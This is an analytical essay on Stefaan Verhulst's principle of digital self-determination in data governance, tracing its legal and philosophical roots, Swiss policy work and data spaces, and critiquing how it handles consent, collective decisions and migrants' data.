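# Stefaan Verhulst on digital self-determination as a principle of data governance

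## Origins: consent, German privacy law and the Swiss network

Digital self-determination is the principle that people should keep a say, individually and as communities, in what others do with data about them, even after others have obtained it. It is a principle of data governance, the field concerned with who may collect, hold and use data, and on what terms. Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher at New York University, has given the fullest statement of the principle, which he developed with Swiss officials and an international group of academics.

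Mobile operators collect phone location records as they run their networks. Verhulst (2023), in *Operationalizing digital self-determination*, points out that the same records can reveal how whole populations move, which helps aid planners during a mass migration or an ecological crisis. This is data reuse, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The phone users are the data subjects, the people the data describes, and they often do not know that the records are being studied.

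Subscribers have agreed, at most, to the operator's terms. For about thirty years, the main way of offering people a choice has been informed consent, the permission a person gives after learning how an organisation will handle the data. Consent suits the original use of the data better than a later one, such as a mobility study, which probably nobody had planned when the subscriber signed. Going back to several million customers for permission is seldom practical. European law also lets organisations process personal data on other grounds, such as the public interest, but those grounds do not start from the subscriber's choice. Swiss policy has favoured the data space, an organisational and technical arrangement through which several parties share data under common rules. An operator, a transport office and a university might belong to one, with rules on which records go to whom and what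 subscribers get to decide.

Verhulst is co-founder and chief research and development officer of The GovLab, a research centre at New York University. His article also lists posts at the ISI Foundation in Turin, at imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at The Data Tank in Brussels. It appeared as a commentary, with no new data, in *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Residency* profile names Verhulst as the journal's Editor-in-Chief in October 2022, when he was working on the article at the foundation's Bellagio Center. He submitted it on 2 November 2022 and the journal accepted it on 4 April 2023. The profile does not show whether he was still editor when it was published. Verhulst declared no competing interest, but acknowledged that the Swiss federal government had supported two studios The GovLab held on migration and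 digital self-determination.

### The census judgment of 1983

The closest legal concept to digital self-determination is the West German right to "informational self-determination". A law of March 1982 ordered a full census and required residents, on pain of a fine, to report their religion, main source of income, qualifications, workplace, journey to work and many details about their homes. Citizens challenged the law. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court let most of the census stand but derived the new right from the constitution's protection of dignity and of the free development of personality.

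The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that computers now let officials store personal details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other sources into a near-complete profile. People who cannot tell who knows what about them will start to behave cautiously. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the individual, because democracy depends on citizens taking part. The court therefore gave individuals the authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. It added that no data is insignificant any longer, because its importance depends on what people do with it and link it to. A phone's position at four in the afternoon, for example, may matter little until someone links it to other data.

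Consent played little part in the ruling. The census was compulsory, and the judges accepted that the state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but they required a clear statute, proportionality and procedural safeguards. Where identifiable data is collected for non-statistical purposes, they also required those purposes to be stated precisely in advance. The clauses they struck down concerned reuse of the data. One let officials correct the civil registers from census returns, and others let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. The judges upheld transfers for scientific purposes.

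The Federal Constitutional Court applied looser rules to statistics, because nobody can list in advance every question that a census will help to answer. Once a statistical office had made the data anonymous, the court saw no harm to personality rights in sharing it. By that reasoning, the subscriber's claim over the phone records weakens once the operator turns them into anonymous counts of journeys, the form in which much of the data is reused. To add anything to the German right, digital self-determination has to give people some say over anonymous aggregates that guide decisions about them.

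*Self-Determination in a Networked Society*, an essay from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies automated decisions, argues that the idea of self-determination over data starts from a confusion. It treats autonomy as a matter of the will and data as a medium of communication, so claiming self-determination over data would be like claiming sole control over English because one speaks it. This objection is strong against theories of data as private property. It is weaker against the 1983 judgment, because the judges had already conceded that personal data mirrors social reality, cannot belong exclusively to the person concerned, and gives nobody absolute control. Still, when many people have a stake in the same data, a right that each holds alone does not settle how they should decide together.

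### Selves and peoples

Verhulst traces digital self-determination to philosophy, psychology and international law, which support different parts of the principle. He does not discuss the German judgment.

Verhulst takes from Kant the duty to respect other people's autonomy and to treat them as ends, never merely as means. (He places Kant's writing in the nineteenth century, but Kant's moral philosophy dates from the 1780s and 1790s.) An operator that sells location records without considering the people in them would plainly violate this duty. But autonomy for Kant means acting on a law that one gives oneself through reason, and a person's mere preferences have no special standing in it. Verhulst wants data holders to respect preferences and expectations as well as rights, so he can't base his principle on Kant alone.

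Verhulst draws on the American social philosopher George Herbert Mead, who held that a self develops through dealings with others. Verhulst concludes that self-determination includes taking account of what others expect, which lets the idea cover communities as well as individuals. He also draws on Simone de Beauvoir, who argued that people should actively shape their lives and identities instead of accepting the roles society gives them. A data profile that labels someone a bad credit risk looks very much like such a role. The two views are in tension, because Mead treats other people's expectations as part of the self while Beauvoir treats them as a pressure to resist, and Verhulst does not choose between them.

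The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguish automatic behaviour from behaviour that a person consciously chooses in order to reach some outcome, and work in their tradition treats the ability to decide for oneself as central to motivation and well-being. This gives Verhulst a reason to expect that people with no say over their data will feel disempowered and lose trust, but he reports no experiment in which people gained more say over data and then trusted its holders more. A well-designed consent screen could also make people feel more in control than they are.

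In international law, self-determination is a right of peoples. Article 1 of both 1966 human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, gives "all peoples" the right to determine their political status and pursue their own development. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples adds rights to practise customs without outside interference and to take part in public affairs. Verhulst reads this body of law as covering states and their individual members, but the covenant text he quotes refers to "peoples", which are neither states nor individuals.

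The difference matters when members of a group disagree. Suppose phone records would reveal the routes a displaced community is taking. Its leaders oppose a study because they fear who might read it, but a member with missing relatives urgently wants one. If the right belongs to each individual, the member may share her own records, and a legislature may override both sides for a public interest. If it belongs to the people, the leaders' refusal may bind her. An individual's refusal also protects little, because the neighbours' phones trace the same roads. Verhulst's definition covers "people's and peoples'" agency but contains no rule for resolving such conflicts. He leaves them to negotiation, in a form that varies with the context, and lists the role that unions and community organisations should play in representing vulnerable groups as a question for further research. That question is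 pressing for migrants, because people from many countries on one road are hardly a "people" in the sense of the covenants.

### Remolina and Findlay's relational self

Remolina and Findlay had already developed a theory of digital self-determination in *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, published in April 2021 through Singapore Management University. They ask whether data subjects can determine themselves at all in a data-driven society. Starting from older theories of self-determination, they work out how digital society affects the "self" in those theories. They find attitudes ranging from selling data as property to broad communal access.

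Findlay (2022), in *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, offers one account of that self. Findlay describes data as essentially "messages between people", which makes it relational and nobody's private possession. In this account, self-determination is a form of self-regulation that deliberately avoids rights, ownership and sovereignty. Data subjects and data users meet in "safe" digital spaces, where they owe one another respect and settle access by mutual consent. The subjects and their communities judge whether a space is safe.

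Verhulst cites the 2021 paper when he argues that persons and data constitute each other. His own account of the online self is more like a list: a virtual persona, one's data, and data about oneself. He also draws a more individual conclusion, that control over how data represents a person is a matter of that person's agency and liberty. He then adds a collective dimension to account for the influence of other people and communities. His definition still includes rights and their enforcement.

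In the phone records example, Findlay would first ask whether the operator, the researchers and the subscribers are treating one another respectfully, and accepts that the process may do no more than tell people where their data is. Verhulst would give the subscribers a claim that somebody should be able to enforce. The two positions are closer in practice, because Verhulst also expects a largely voluntary arrangement and compares it to self-regulation, which he admits is weakly enforced. Findlay argues that companies that profit from the present system would join because cooperation will open up more access than it takes away, as compulsory licensing once did for patents. Findlay gives no figures to support this analogy, and the companies with the most data have the least need of new access.

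### The Swiss government and its networks

Switzerland helped take the idea beyond academic journals. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Digital Self-Determination* (2025) dates the national Digital Self-Determination Network to 2019, but other official accounts differ. At the Internet Governance Forum's *OF28 Swiss Open Forum on Self-Determination in the Digital Space* (2020), a Swiss speaker traced the first thinking to two years earlier and mentioned "a kind of a national network", while a 2022 government report dates the network's start to May 2021. Most likely, the network began as an informal group and was formally launched later. Its organisers were the communications office, the foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences and the Swiss Data Alliance.

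The Swiss government's digital strategy of September 2020 introduced digital self-determination at federal level. Two months later, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2020) made it one of four fields of action in its digital foreign policy, alongside cybersecurity, digital governance and prosperity. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Digital Self-Determination Research Sprint*, the Harvard centre and the Digital Asia Hub ran an online programme for 25 students from 21 countries from March to May 2021. Verhulst, Remolina, Findlay and Roger Dubach of the Swiss foreign ministry contributed, and the students produced a syllabus and a Wikipedia entry.

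On 30 March 2022 the Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, adopted measures to promote trustworthy data spaces and digital self-determination at home and abroad. The departments responsible for communications (DETEC) and foreign affairs (DFAE) had laid the groundwork in *Création d'espaces de données fiables, sur la base de l'autodétermination numérique* (2022). They saw data accumulating on a few large platforms, other organisations unable or unwilling to use the data they had, and growing public distrust. They wanted to both protect data and use it, reasoning that people who control their data will trust the system more and so share more. They proposed a voluntary code of conduct, a study of whether Switzerland needs a national contact point for data spaces, and work on common international standards. They also had a commercial motive, since compatible rules could help a mid-sized,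 highly connected economy reach foreign markets, including the European Union.

DETEC and DFAE based the principle on existing law, mainly a right to informational self-determination, the term the German judges had used. Findlay would move away from rights altogether, so the project's partners disagreed about the principle's foundations. They also meant different things by "collective". In the Swiss report, the individual side consists of knowledge, free choice and the capacity to act on it. The collective side starts with the self's social and cultural setting but then turns to sharing data, treating some of it as a public good and using it to address common problems. This offers little support to an indigenous people that wants to keep its data to itself. The report does count companies among those who should be self-determined, and the departments cited freedom of contract and economic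 freedom in support.

The International Network on Digital Self-Determination lists five founding members in *Announcing the International Digital Self-Determination Network*: the Swiss Directorate of International Law, Singapore Management University's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the Global Tech Policy Practice at the Technical University of Munich, and The GovLab. Verhulst was running a migration studio with the network in 2021 and 2022. On 17 January 2024, Dubach launched the network's website at a side event of the World Economic Forum in Davos. The launch of the network itself is usually dated to that month because its own headline announced an "official launch" in Davos. Three of the five people the network lists as core partners work for the Swiss directorate; the others are Findlay and Verhulst.

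Agreement within this small circle counts for less than it seems to because its members draw on each other's work. Verhulst takes his definition of a data space from the Swiss report, and his article grew out of the network's deliberations. In *Navigating Today’s Geopolitical Landscape through the Lens of Digital Sovereignty*, Dubach (2024) in turn explained Swiss policy using Verhulst's three asymmetries of data, information and agency, and his plan for putting the principle into practice.

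Dubach also gave the clearest example of what the government wanted. Swiss farmers send production data to federal and cantonal offices to receive subsidies, and those who want organic certification must enter the same data again for a private body. In a trustworthy data space, the farmer would enter it once, approve its transfer to the certifier, and could withdraw the approval later. The example is attractive but easy, because the farmer is known, the recipient is named and the farmer clearly benefits, none of which is true of the subscribers in a mobility study.

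## The 2023 argument: unequal power over data and a new principle

Phones, sensors and apps produce data that could improve research and public policy, but Verhulst's article complains that much of it is wasted in silos where outsiders cannot use it. Verhulst blames three inequalities, which he calls asymmetries. In a data asymmetry, people who could put data to good use cannot get it, as when an aid agency asks a mobile operator for location records and gets no reply. In an information asymmetry, the holder of data knows more about it than everyone else does. A researcher may never request a useful dataset because its holder has not disclosed that it exists. In an agency asymmetry, one party decides how to use the data and the people affected have little or no say. Verhulst gives the example of children, whose movements and communications leave a trail of data every day. Neither they nor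 their caregivers have much influence over its use or reuse.

Solving the first two problems can leave the agency asymmetry in place. A school authority could open its data on pupils' movements to researchers and tell every family clearly who is using it, without asking the parents anything. Wider access can even make matters worse. Verhulst cites Dan Awrey and Joshua Macey on open finance, in which banks share customers' records with other firms. They expect it to increase competition at first, but later to give a few data aggregators enormous market power.

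A Kenyan example supports treating agency as a separate problem. González Alarcón and Verhulst summarise a June 2023 panel in Turin at which Claude Kamau of Strathmore University described a market where one company has 99 percent of mobile money services. This gives the company data on what people spend, where they are and whom they pay. The summary says that customers lack agency because they lack information. The monopoly seems a better explanation, since even a perfectly informed customer would have almost no other provider to choose.

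Verhulst wants to correct all three asymmetries together, but the remedies can conflict, because ending a data asymmetry means more reuse and ending an agency asymmetry gives people the power to stop it. He expects that people who have a say will be more trusting and so accept reuse more readily. That may often be true, but some will still refuse.

### The case against consent and ownership

Organisations usually respond to complaints about information and power by asking for consent. Verhulst finds four faults with this approach. First, the subscriber can only accept or decline, and adding more boxes to the form does not capture how an operator may combine and reuse location records. Second, the form seldom describes the risks or possible later uses. Third, each person consents individually, although a map of journeys can affect a whole neighbourhood, including residents who declined. Fourth,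 consent covers only the original purpose, although Verhulst sees most of the public benefit in reuse.

Some researchers have tried more open-ended forms of consent, but Verhulst replies that these also have ethical limits and can hinder qualitative research. He says that the other legal grounds in European law have limitations too, but does not say what they are. This omission matters because, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out, companies often rely on those grounds when consent does not fit.

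Another remedy would make data the private property of the person it describes. Verhulst objects that this would turn data into a commodity and undermine a public good. Economists call a good public when it is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be prevented from using it. Verhulst says data is both by definition, but a few lines later he retreats to the view that it is neither solely a public good nor solely a private one. The first claim conflicts with his opening complaint that organisations hoard data, since hoarding prevents others from using it.

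Verhulst's objection to ownership still holds after the correction, because it depends only on data being non-rivalrous. If a second use of the location records takes nothing away from the first user, a property right that lets each subscriber block that use prevents some benefit. But he has to give up the suggestion that data is public by nature, because whoever controls the server decides who can use the data. That control is why power over data matters.

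He discusses collective ownership as "data sovereignty", which he describes as control by a single political entity. He again worries about privatising a public good and adds that no clear, enforceable law supports group ownership. Personal information management systems let individuals choose which of their data to share, but Verhulst fears that control would pass to the companies running them. The systems are also vulnerable to hacking, and few people have adopted them because nobody has made a convincing business case. He calls their potential "more conceptual than proven".

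Some of these objections to the rivals also apply to digital self-determination. In 2023 it too lacked an enforceable body of law and a track record, and Verhulst calls his account preliminary and conjectural.

### The definition and its five features

Verhulst's one-sentence working definition begins with "respecting, embedding, and enforcing", three verbs he does not explain. On a natural reading, an operator respects its subscribers' wishes by taking account of them and embeds them by building them into its systems and contracts. Enforcing them requires someone who can make the operator comply, and Verhulst does not specify who in the definition.

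"People's and peoples'" covers both individuals and groups. The definition lists five things that others must respect: agency, rights, interests, preferences and expectations. These can easily conflict. For example, a subscriber may prefer never to share her location but still have an interest in a good evacuation plan, and Verhulst does not rank the preference and the interest against each other.

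The most important part of Verhulst's principle is that it covers the whole data life cycle, which he divides into collection, processing, sharing, analysis and use. People are usually asked for consent at collection, but under his principle they keep a say at every later stage. An operator that wanted to pass records to a university would have to agree terms for that step, and an agency acting on the results might have to agree further terms. This addresses the complaint that consent covers only the first use. It also creates more decisions, and few subscribers could take part in all of them without a representative.

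The definition ends by requiring a "mutually beneficial manner for all parties involved", which Verhulst qualifies in two footnotes. In one, he says that organisations should work openly with people and align reuse with everyone's interests, and that they can gain a social license in return, meaning a community's continuing acceptance of what they do with data. In the other, he says that the parties can include individuals, community members and "those that have or need data". The operator and the aid agency are therefore parties that the arrangement must also benefit. Read literally, this would stop subscribers from insisting on a deletion that costs the operator money and brings it nothing, which is an odd result for a principle of self-determination. The footnotes make more sense as advice to organisations that already want to cooperate than as a test of which uses to allow.

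Verhulst describes five features of the principle. It concerns agency over data and has an individual and a collective side. It matters most for vulnerable and marginalised people, who tend to know least about what others do with their data. Verhulst sees a "strong redistributive dimension" here, which is hard to reconcile with mutual benefit because redistribution normally requires somebody to give something up. He could answer that companies would give up some control and receive trust and access in exchange.

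The remaining features concern method. Terms should vary with the data, the stage of its life cycle and the people involved. Verhulst calls this flexibility "productive ambiguity", but someone must still be able to enforce whatever the parties agree. They should reach agreement through principled negotiation, in which each side explains its underlying interests instead of defending an opening demand, and both judge proposals by objective criteria. Verhulst says that this helps to balance unequal power. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who popularised the method, were more cautious. They taught that a party's bargaining power depends mainly on how well it would do without an agreement. If a refugee and an operator fail to agree, the refugee may go without food while the operator still has the records.

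### Migrants and their data

Verhulst applies the principle to migrants. One of his examples is the biometric system that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, launched at a camp in Malawi in 2013. It stores fingerprints, iris scans and face scans, which the agency uses to check who may receive food rations, housing and spending allowances. Verhulst does not report what choice the refugees in Malawi had, but events in Bangladesh show that having a choice can mean little.

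The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) describes 300 to 400 families in two camps who lost food aid and cooking fuel after refusing to give fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR said that biometrics prevent fraud and keep donors' confidence, and that the families could still use clinics and schools. A refugee representative said clinics had turned people away. UNHCR's 2015 policy requires consent to be "freely given, specific and informed".

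An earlier dispute concerned sharing refugees' data with Myanmar, the country they had fled. In Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), one of 24 refugees interviewed said he felt unable to refuse because he needed the identity card. UNHCR replied that staff had asked about data sharing separately, had counselled refugees in their own languages and had made clear that they were free to refuse. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person who depends on an agency for food may not believe it is safe to refuse, even when an official says it is.

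Verhulst's four faults of consent do not include the inability to refuse. A refugee could have perfect information and a form with finely graded choices, and still be in no position to say no. Under his principle, refugees or their representatives would negotiate, before enrolment began, how long UNHCR keeps the scans, who else receives them, and what other proof of identity it will accept. But UNHCR could listen and then change nothing. The families in Bangladesh had already held a sit-in, written to the authorities and complained to four UN special rapporteurs, and they still needed a body with the power to restore their rations.

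EUMigraTool, another of the examples, is software that forecasts how many asylum seekers will arrive in EU countries. Verhulst describes it as using data from migrants, drawn from video, web news and social media. *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024), however, reports that its short-term model combines news headlines with official asylum statistics and uses no personal data for its predictions. Seventeen NGOs helped to design and test the tool. Developers and NGOs therefore make the decisions, and migrants have no personal records to withhold. The models cover departures from Syria, Nigeria, Mali and Venezuela, so many of the people with most at stake may not have left home yet.

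Consent does not apply here, so the collective side of Verhulst's principle would add something new. Migrants' representatives could help decide whether anyone should make such forecasts and who may see them. Organisations that want to protect migrants already disagree about this. In Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*, addressed to the project behind the tool, civil society groups demanded an immediate halt because border authorities would probably use the forecasts to stop people crossing. In CORDIS's *Predictive tool to help NGOs better manage migrant needs*, an EU research summary, Blasi says the tool is for NGOs, not governments. But the project also publishes open reports for policymakers every six months, so some of its analysis reaches governments.

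Verhulst gives one sentence to Karim, a chatbot that the company X2AI built to offer virtual psychotherapy to Syrians in the Zaatari refugee camp. He does not say who could read the conversations or decide what happened to them. His principle would give users a say in how long the company keeps the transcripts and whether it may reuse them, for example in research. A collective decision would be a poor guide here, because a person who had described being tortured should be able to refuse even if most of the camp voted to release therapy transcripts to researchers.

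The examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, because nobody in them gave migrants the kind of say that Verhulst recommends and observed what changed. The later version by the International Network on Digital Self-Determination, *New Use Case Digital Self-Determination of Migrants*, adds proposals such as "data advocates" and a portal through which migrants could ask to be forgotten, also without a trial. It lists user consent among the principles for a charter, so consent returns as part of the remedy.

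### Four kinds of implementation

Verhulst sorts the practical work into processes, people and organisations, policies, and products and technologies. His main example of a process is the data assembly, where members of the public and data holders meet to work out conditions for reuse. Among people and organisations, he gives a large role to data stewards, who are responsible for making their organisation's data available for public benefit. A policy might be a code of conduct that turns general commitments into rules for one sector. His example of a technology is the trusted data space.

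In the Bangladeshi camps, an assembly could propose terms for the scans, a steward inside UNHCR could get the agency to adopt them, and a data space could limit which partners see the records. But the steward would still be UNHCR's employee, and the assembly could only advise unless someone had agreed in advance to follow its proposals. The code of conduct comes closest to enforcement, because Verhulst expects it could create a monitoring body with power to sanction members who break the rules.

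### Where the argument is weakest

Verhulst wants trusted intermediaries to negotiate for migrants, but later promises that his principle will make intermediaries less necessary. His best defence is that he objects only to dominant intermediaries. A refugee association that its members can replace is very different from a platform that everybody has to use. But small intermediaries can grow. Verhulst warns that intermediaries may raise costs and create new asymmetries, and he asks in his closing research questions how to keep them from becoming choke points. He also wants regulation to keep them neutral. An intermediary that argues for refugees against UNHCR is not neutral, and Verhulst does not say whether intermediaries should be advocates or neutral parties.

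Enforcement raises a similar difficulty, because Verhulst wants the arrangement to be largely voluntary. Contracts are a partial answer, because people choose whether to sign and the terms then bind them. A code of conduct with a monitoring body would work in much the same way. But neither binds an organisation that declines to join, and a powerful organisation has little reason to join. Findlay is content with self-regulation, but *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) proposes red lines that nominal consent cannot override. A rule that no agency may make food conditional on an iris scan would settle the Bangladeshi dispute without negotiation, but fixed prohibitions are less help in deciding which of many harmless-looking reuses to permit.

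Verhulst has since moved towards treating the principle as a complement to existing models of data governance, which is how he and Marcucci present it in *Situating Digital Self-Determination (DSD)*. On that view, the law could set a minimum and negotiation could add to it. This is easier to defend than treating the principle as a replacement for consent and ownership, but it leaves the strongest protection to the law.

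Negotiation also has to settle disputes between a community and its members, for which the definition has no rule. Verhulst's best answer is to appeal to objective criteria, but the parties may disagree about those too. AlgorithmWatch also objects to informational self-determination because control over data removes the friction with other people's wills that autonomy needs. This objection largely doesn't apply to Verhulst's proposal, since negotiation involves plenty of friction, but he needs a way to end that friction.

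The definition has the same gap when no use of the data benefits everyone. The cautious reading is that the reuse should not go ahead. That would give every party, including the company, a veto, which helps most whoever is content with the present situation. If talks over the phone records fail, the aid agency gets nothing, the subscribers gain no new say over the records, and the operator keeps using them as before.

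### Reforming consent instead

Kyi and colleagues start from nearly the same faults in consent but would keep it and have groups give it. A regulator or company would submit a written request describing how it wants to use data. Organisers would then draw a random panel that matches the population in age, gender and other traits, and perhaps in attitudes to privacy. The panel would hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, deliberate about one purpose at a time, and accept it, reject it or attach conditions. It would pass on a recommendation only if at least 75 percent of members agreed, and a fresh panel would meet when the technology or the law changed.

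The researchers work through two invented cases. In one, a panel lets websites collect data to improve their design but not to run advertising experiments. In the other, a panel refuses to let platforms sell users' old photographs to a start-up for training an image generator, because the users could not have foreseen this use. The researchers made up both outcomes as an exercise in speculative design, so, like Verhulst's migration case, they are not a real test. The supporting evidence comes from other settings. In one study of citizens' assemblies, three quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90 percent agreement. This is encouraging, but most of those assemblies were advising governments on public policy and did not have to negotiate with a company that stood to lose revenue.

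The proposal answers some questions that Verhulst leaves open. The panel sets the default and an individual may opt out, so each has a defined role when they disagree. Groups with particular risks, such as children, can have their own panels. A public authority would run the process, so the panel's recommendations are more likely to be enforced than the results of a voluntary negotiation, although the authority could reject a recommendation if it explained why. Kyi and colleagues admit that individuals would lose some autonomy, that the process would take time and that companies might try to manipulate it. They also concede that a group decision may not meet the European requirement that consent be specific, and suggest that panels could instead set defaults for individuals to accept or change.

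Verhulst disagrees with Kyi and colleagues less than his attack on consent suggests. He praises data assemblies partly because they help practitioners to obtain "responsibly informed consent from the public", which is close to what Kyi and colleagues want. Their opt-out is also hard to carry out where collective consent is most useful. They turn to panels for the photographs because finding everyone who appears in them is nearly impossible. A company that cannot find those people to ask their permission will also struggle to find and remove the pictures of anyone who opts out.

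## From principle to procedure: Swiss data spaces, 2023 to 2026

The Swiss government started with a code of conduct, the one instrument on Verhulst's 2023 list that he expected to bring some enforcement power. The Federal Council's *Code of Conduct for operating trustworthy data spaces based on digital self-determination* (2023), dated 8 December, offers voluntary guidance to anyone who runs or joins a data space. It has four principles. Transparency means participants can find out where data came from and what others do with it. Control means they can manage their own data, including its transfer to outsiders. Fairness covers proportionality, equal treatment and the balancing of interests, and effectiveness covers practical matters such as compatible systems and adaptable rules. The code makes 18 recommendations under these principles, with suggested measures for four roles. A governance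 authority sets the rules of the data space, intermediaries run the exchange, providers decide whether to grant access to data, and users work with the data.

The code gives no separate role to the person the data describes. In the mobility study, the phone company would be the provider and the university the user. A subscriber becomes a provider only if she enters her own data, and under the code she may have no direct relationship with the data space. The principle of control extends to "all actors", meaning those who hold a role. A university that finds a new purpose for the records should therefore inform the other actors, which include the phone company but not the subscriber. She keeps the rights she already had under data protection law.

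The code also lacks the monitoring body that Verhulst had hoped for. Signatories are to publish regular reports in a standard format, and they may add peer review or data assemblies. The Federal Council assumes that everyone has an interest in trustworthy data spaces and therefore a reason to comply. That is doubtful for a company that already has the records and a buyer for them. The Swiss constitution requires public bodies to have a legal basis for what they do, so the code can only help them draft one.

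### The unfinished law

Officials were still writing the code when *Daten selbstbestimmt teilen* (2023), a fact sheet from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), listed it alongside a parliamentary motion for a framework law on the secondary use of data, as data reuse is usually called in Switzerland. The upper house's science and education committee had proposed the motion (22.3890) in August 2022. According to *Rückblick Sommersession Nationalrat* (2023), a review by digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation, the law should set common principles and definitions for data spaces and allow the government to start building infrastructure in strategically important fields.

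Frick reports in *Rahmengesetz für die Sekundärnutzung von Daten* (2023) that a committee minority led by Mauro Tuena of the Swiss People's Party thought the existing data protection and statistics acts were enough. The lower house nevertheless passed the motion in June 2023 by 133 votes to 46, with the government's support. In the code, the Federal Council acknowledged that the new law might supplement or replace the code.

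A law could bind organisations that would never sign a voluntary code, but this one is mainly meant to increase data reuse. The Swiss Times' *Federal government wants to better evaluate and reuse collected data* gives the example of combining education, tourism and migration data to assess measures against the shortage of skilled hospitality workers. Officials could do this without giving the workers or migrants any new say in how the data is used. In Verhulst's terms, the law might end a data asymmetry without changing the agency asymmetry.

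The government told the justice department to produce the legal basis by the end of 2026. Polynomics, a consultancy, says the Federal Office of Justice is examining the options. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection regulation in Federal Council 2026 objectives* records that on 8 September 2025 the Federal Council named the law among its priorities for 2026. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft or opened a consultation.

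Digital self-determination has a modest place in the wider policy. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Datenökosystem Schweiz* (2025) centres its vision on reusing data for prosperity, public welfare and science. It mentions digital self-determination as something to promote while strengthening trust in the lawful use of data.

### A manual for data spaces

The International Network on Digital Self-Determination published use cases in 2024 in fields such as open finance, mobile money, education and tourism in Lucerne. In *A Roadmap for Digital Self-Determination in Data Spaces*, Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2026) found that the principle was still "largely conceptual" in Switzerland. The roadmap, written with regular guidance from federal officials, is for the people who design and run data spaces. It has four phases: set up the governance of the data space, find out what people expect, turn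 those expectations into binding rules, and keep testing whether the rules work. Operators are supposed to return to earlier phases when a later one exposes a problem.

In the first phase, operators settle the purpose of the data space, its principles, its decision-making processes and its day-to-day policies. They can check this work with the roadmap's questionnaire, which has 72 questions worth one to three points each. A total of 172 or more means the data space has "strongly embedded" digital self-determination in all four areas.

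The scoring doesn't support that description. The section on practices and policies, which covers the enforceable rules, has 22 questions. An operator who scored the minimum on all of them and the maximum on the other 50 would have exactly 172 points and reach the top band. (The bands also overlap, since the middle one runs from 107 to 215.) Verhulst and colleagues do advise operators to look at their weakest area and, if possible, to fill in the questionnaire with stakeholders. Requiring a minimum score in each area would be safer, particularly when operators score themselves.

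### Asking people what they expect

The second phase should take place before anyone collects or reuses the data. Verhulst and colleagues arrange the ways of involving people on a four-level ladder. At the bottom, notices and briefings only inform people. On the second level, public meetings, focus groups and surveys let people respond, but seldom reveal why they hold a view. On the third, randomly selected panels, online platforms and standing advisory boards let people discuss a proposal and suggest changes. At the top, collaborative methods are supposed to give people formal power. An oversight committee may audit the data space, handle complaints and decide on budgets.

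Hackathons are also on the top level, which seems a mistake. Residents who spend a weekend designing an app have no authority over who sees their records, and an advisory board whose advice operators usually follow would give them more say. The ladder is most useful for showing how far participation usually falls short of shared control. But operators choose the level, after asking themselves how much influence they are prepared to give away, so the agency asymmetry is present from the start.

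If participation goes well, the data space may gain a social license. A company can comply with every law and still lack one, for example if subscribers are outraged that it sold their location records. Unlike consent, a social license comes from a community and involves no signature. It therefore suits uses that affect whole neighbourhoods, but it is hard to verify, because people who don't object may accept the project or may not have heard of it.

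During the COVID-19 pandemic, the GovLab tried to find out what kinds of data reuse a community would accept. In 2020 it worked with New York City's public libraries to hold three remote panels, known as the Data Assembly. Fifty-five randomly selected New Yorkers joined policymakers, data holders and civil rights advocates to discuss specific proposals for reusing data. They set out priorities, conditions and safeguards, and their recommendations informed a public framework for the city's response. Verhulst and colleagues do not report which conditions the city adopted, or whether any data holder dropped a project because of those conditions.

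Random selection makes it less likely that only enthusiasts and opponents turn up, but it does not allow 55 people to accept a project on behalf of a city of more than eight million. People who have discussed a project with experts may also come to accept it while their neighbours, who have not, still object. A panel is therefore better evidence of what informed residents would tolerate than of an existing social license.

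Health Data Research Network Canada went further towards usable rules. In 2024 it ran a large public and patient exercise to establish which uses and users of health data had a social license. The exercise produced 85 requirements on benefits, fairness, oversight, privacy and transparency. Participants supported the use of health data under certain conditions, but still worried about commercial use and about data on marginalised groups. These requirements are easier to check than a general feeling of trust, but someone still has to enforce them.

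In New Zealand, for example, researchers keep their access to the national statistics office's Integrated Data Infrastructure only if they follow a framework that provides for Māori participation and oversight. Losing access is a real penalty for those whose work depends on the data.

The roadmap has no comparable answer for communities whose members disagree. If consensus fails, it advises operators to "design a fair deliberation process", which does not fill the gap in Verhulst's 2023 definition.

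### Turning expectations into rules

The third phase is the most important because without it participation changes nothing. Verhulst and colleagues admit that "participatory processes rarely feed directly into contractual drafting today." They list instruments that could put people's expectations into practice, including a rulebook that binds every participant, statutes that reserve board seats for the public, data sharing agreements, access controls and audits. Some do not exist yet. Switzerland, for example, has no national template for a rulebook.

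The roadmap gives consent a larger role than Verhulst's earlier criticism would suggest. It describes consent as still the key mechanism in Swiss data protection law, although the law also recognises other grounds. The rules of the data space would determine when an organisation must ask for consent, what the consent covers, how people can withdraw it and which changes require asking again. A community could also decide that individual consent is not enough for some uses. It is sensible for the community to set limits and for each person to choose within them, but this leaves open whether a community may permit a use that an individual refuses. Verhulst and colleagues concede that the full model may need new law.

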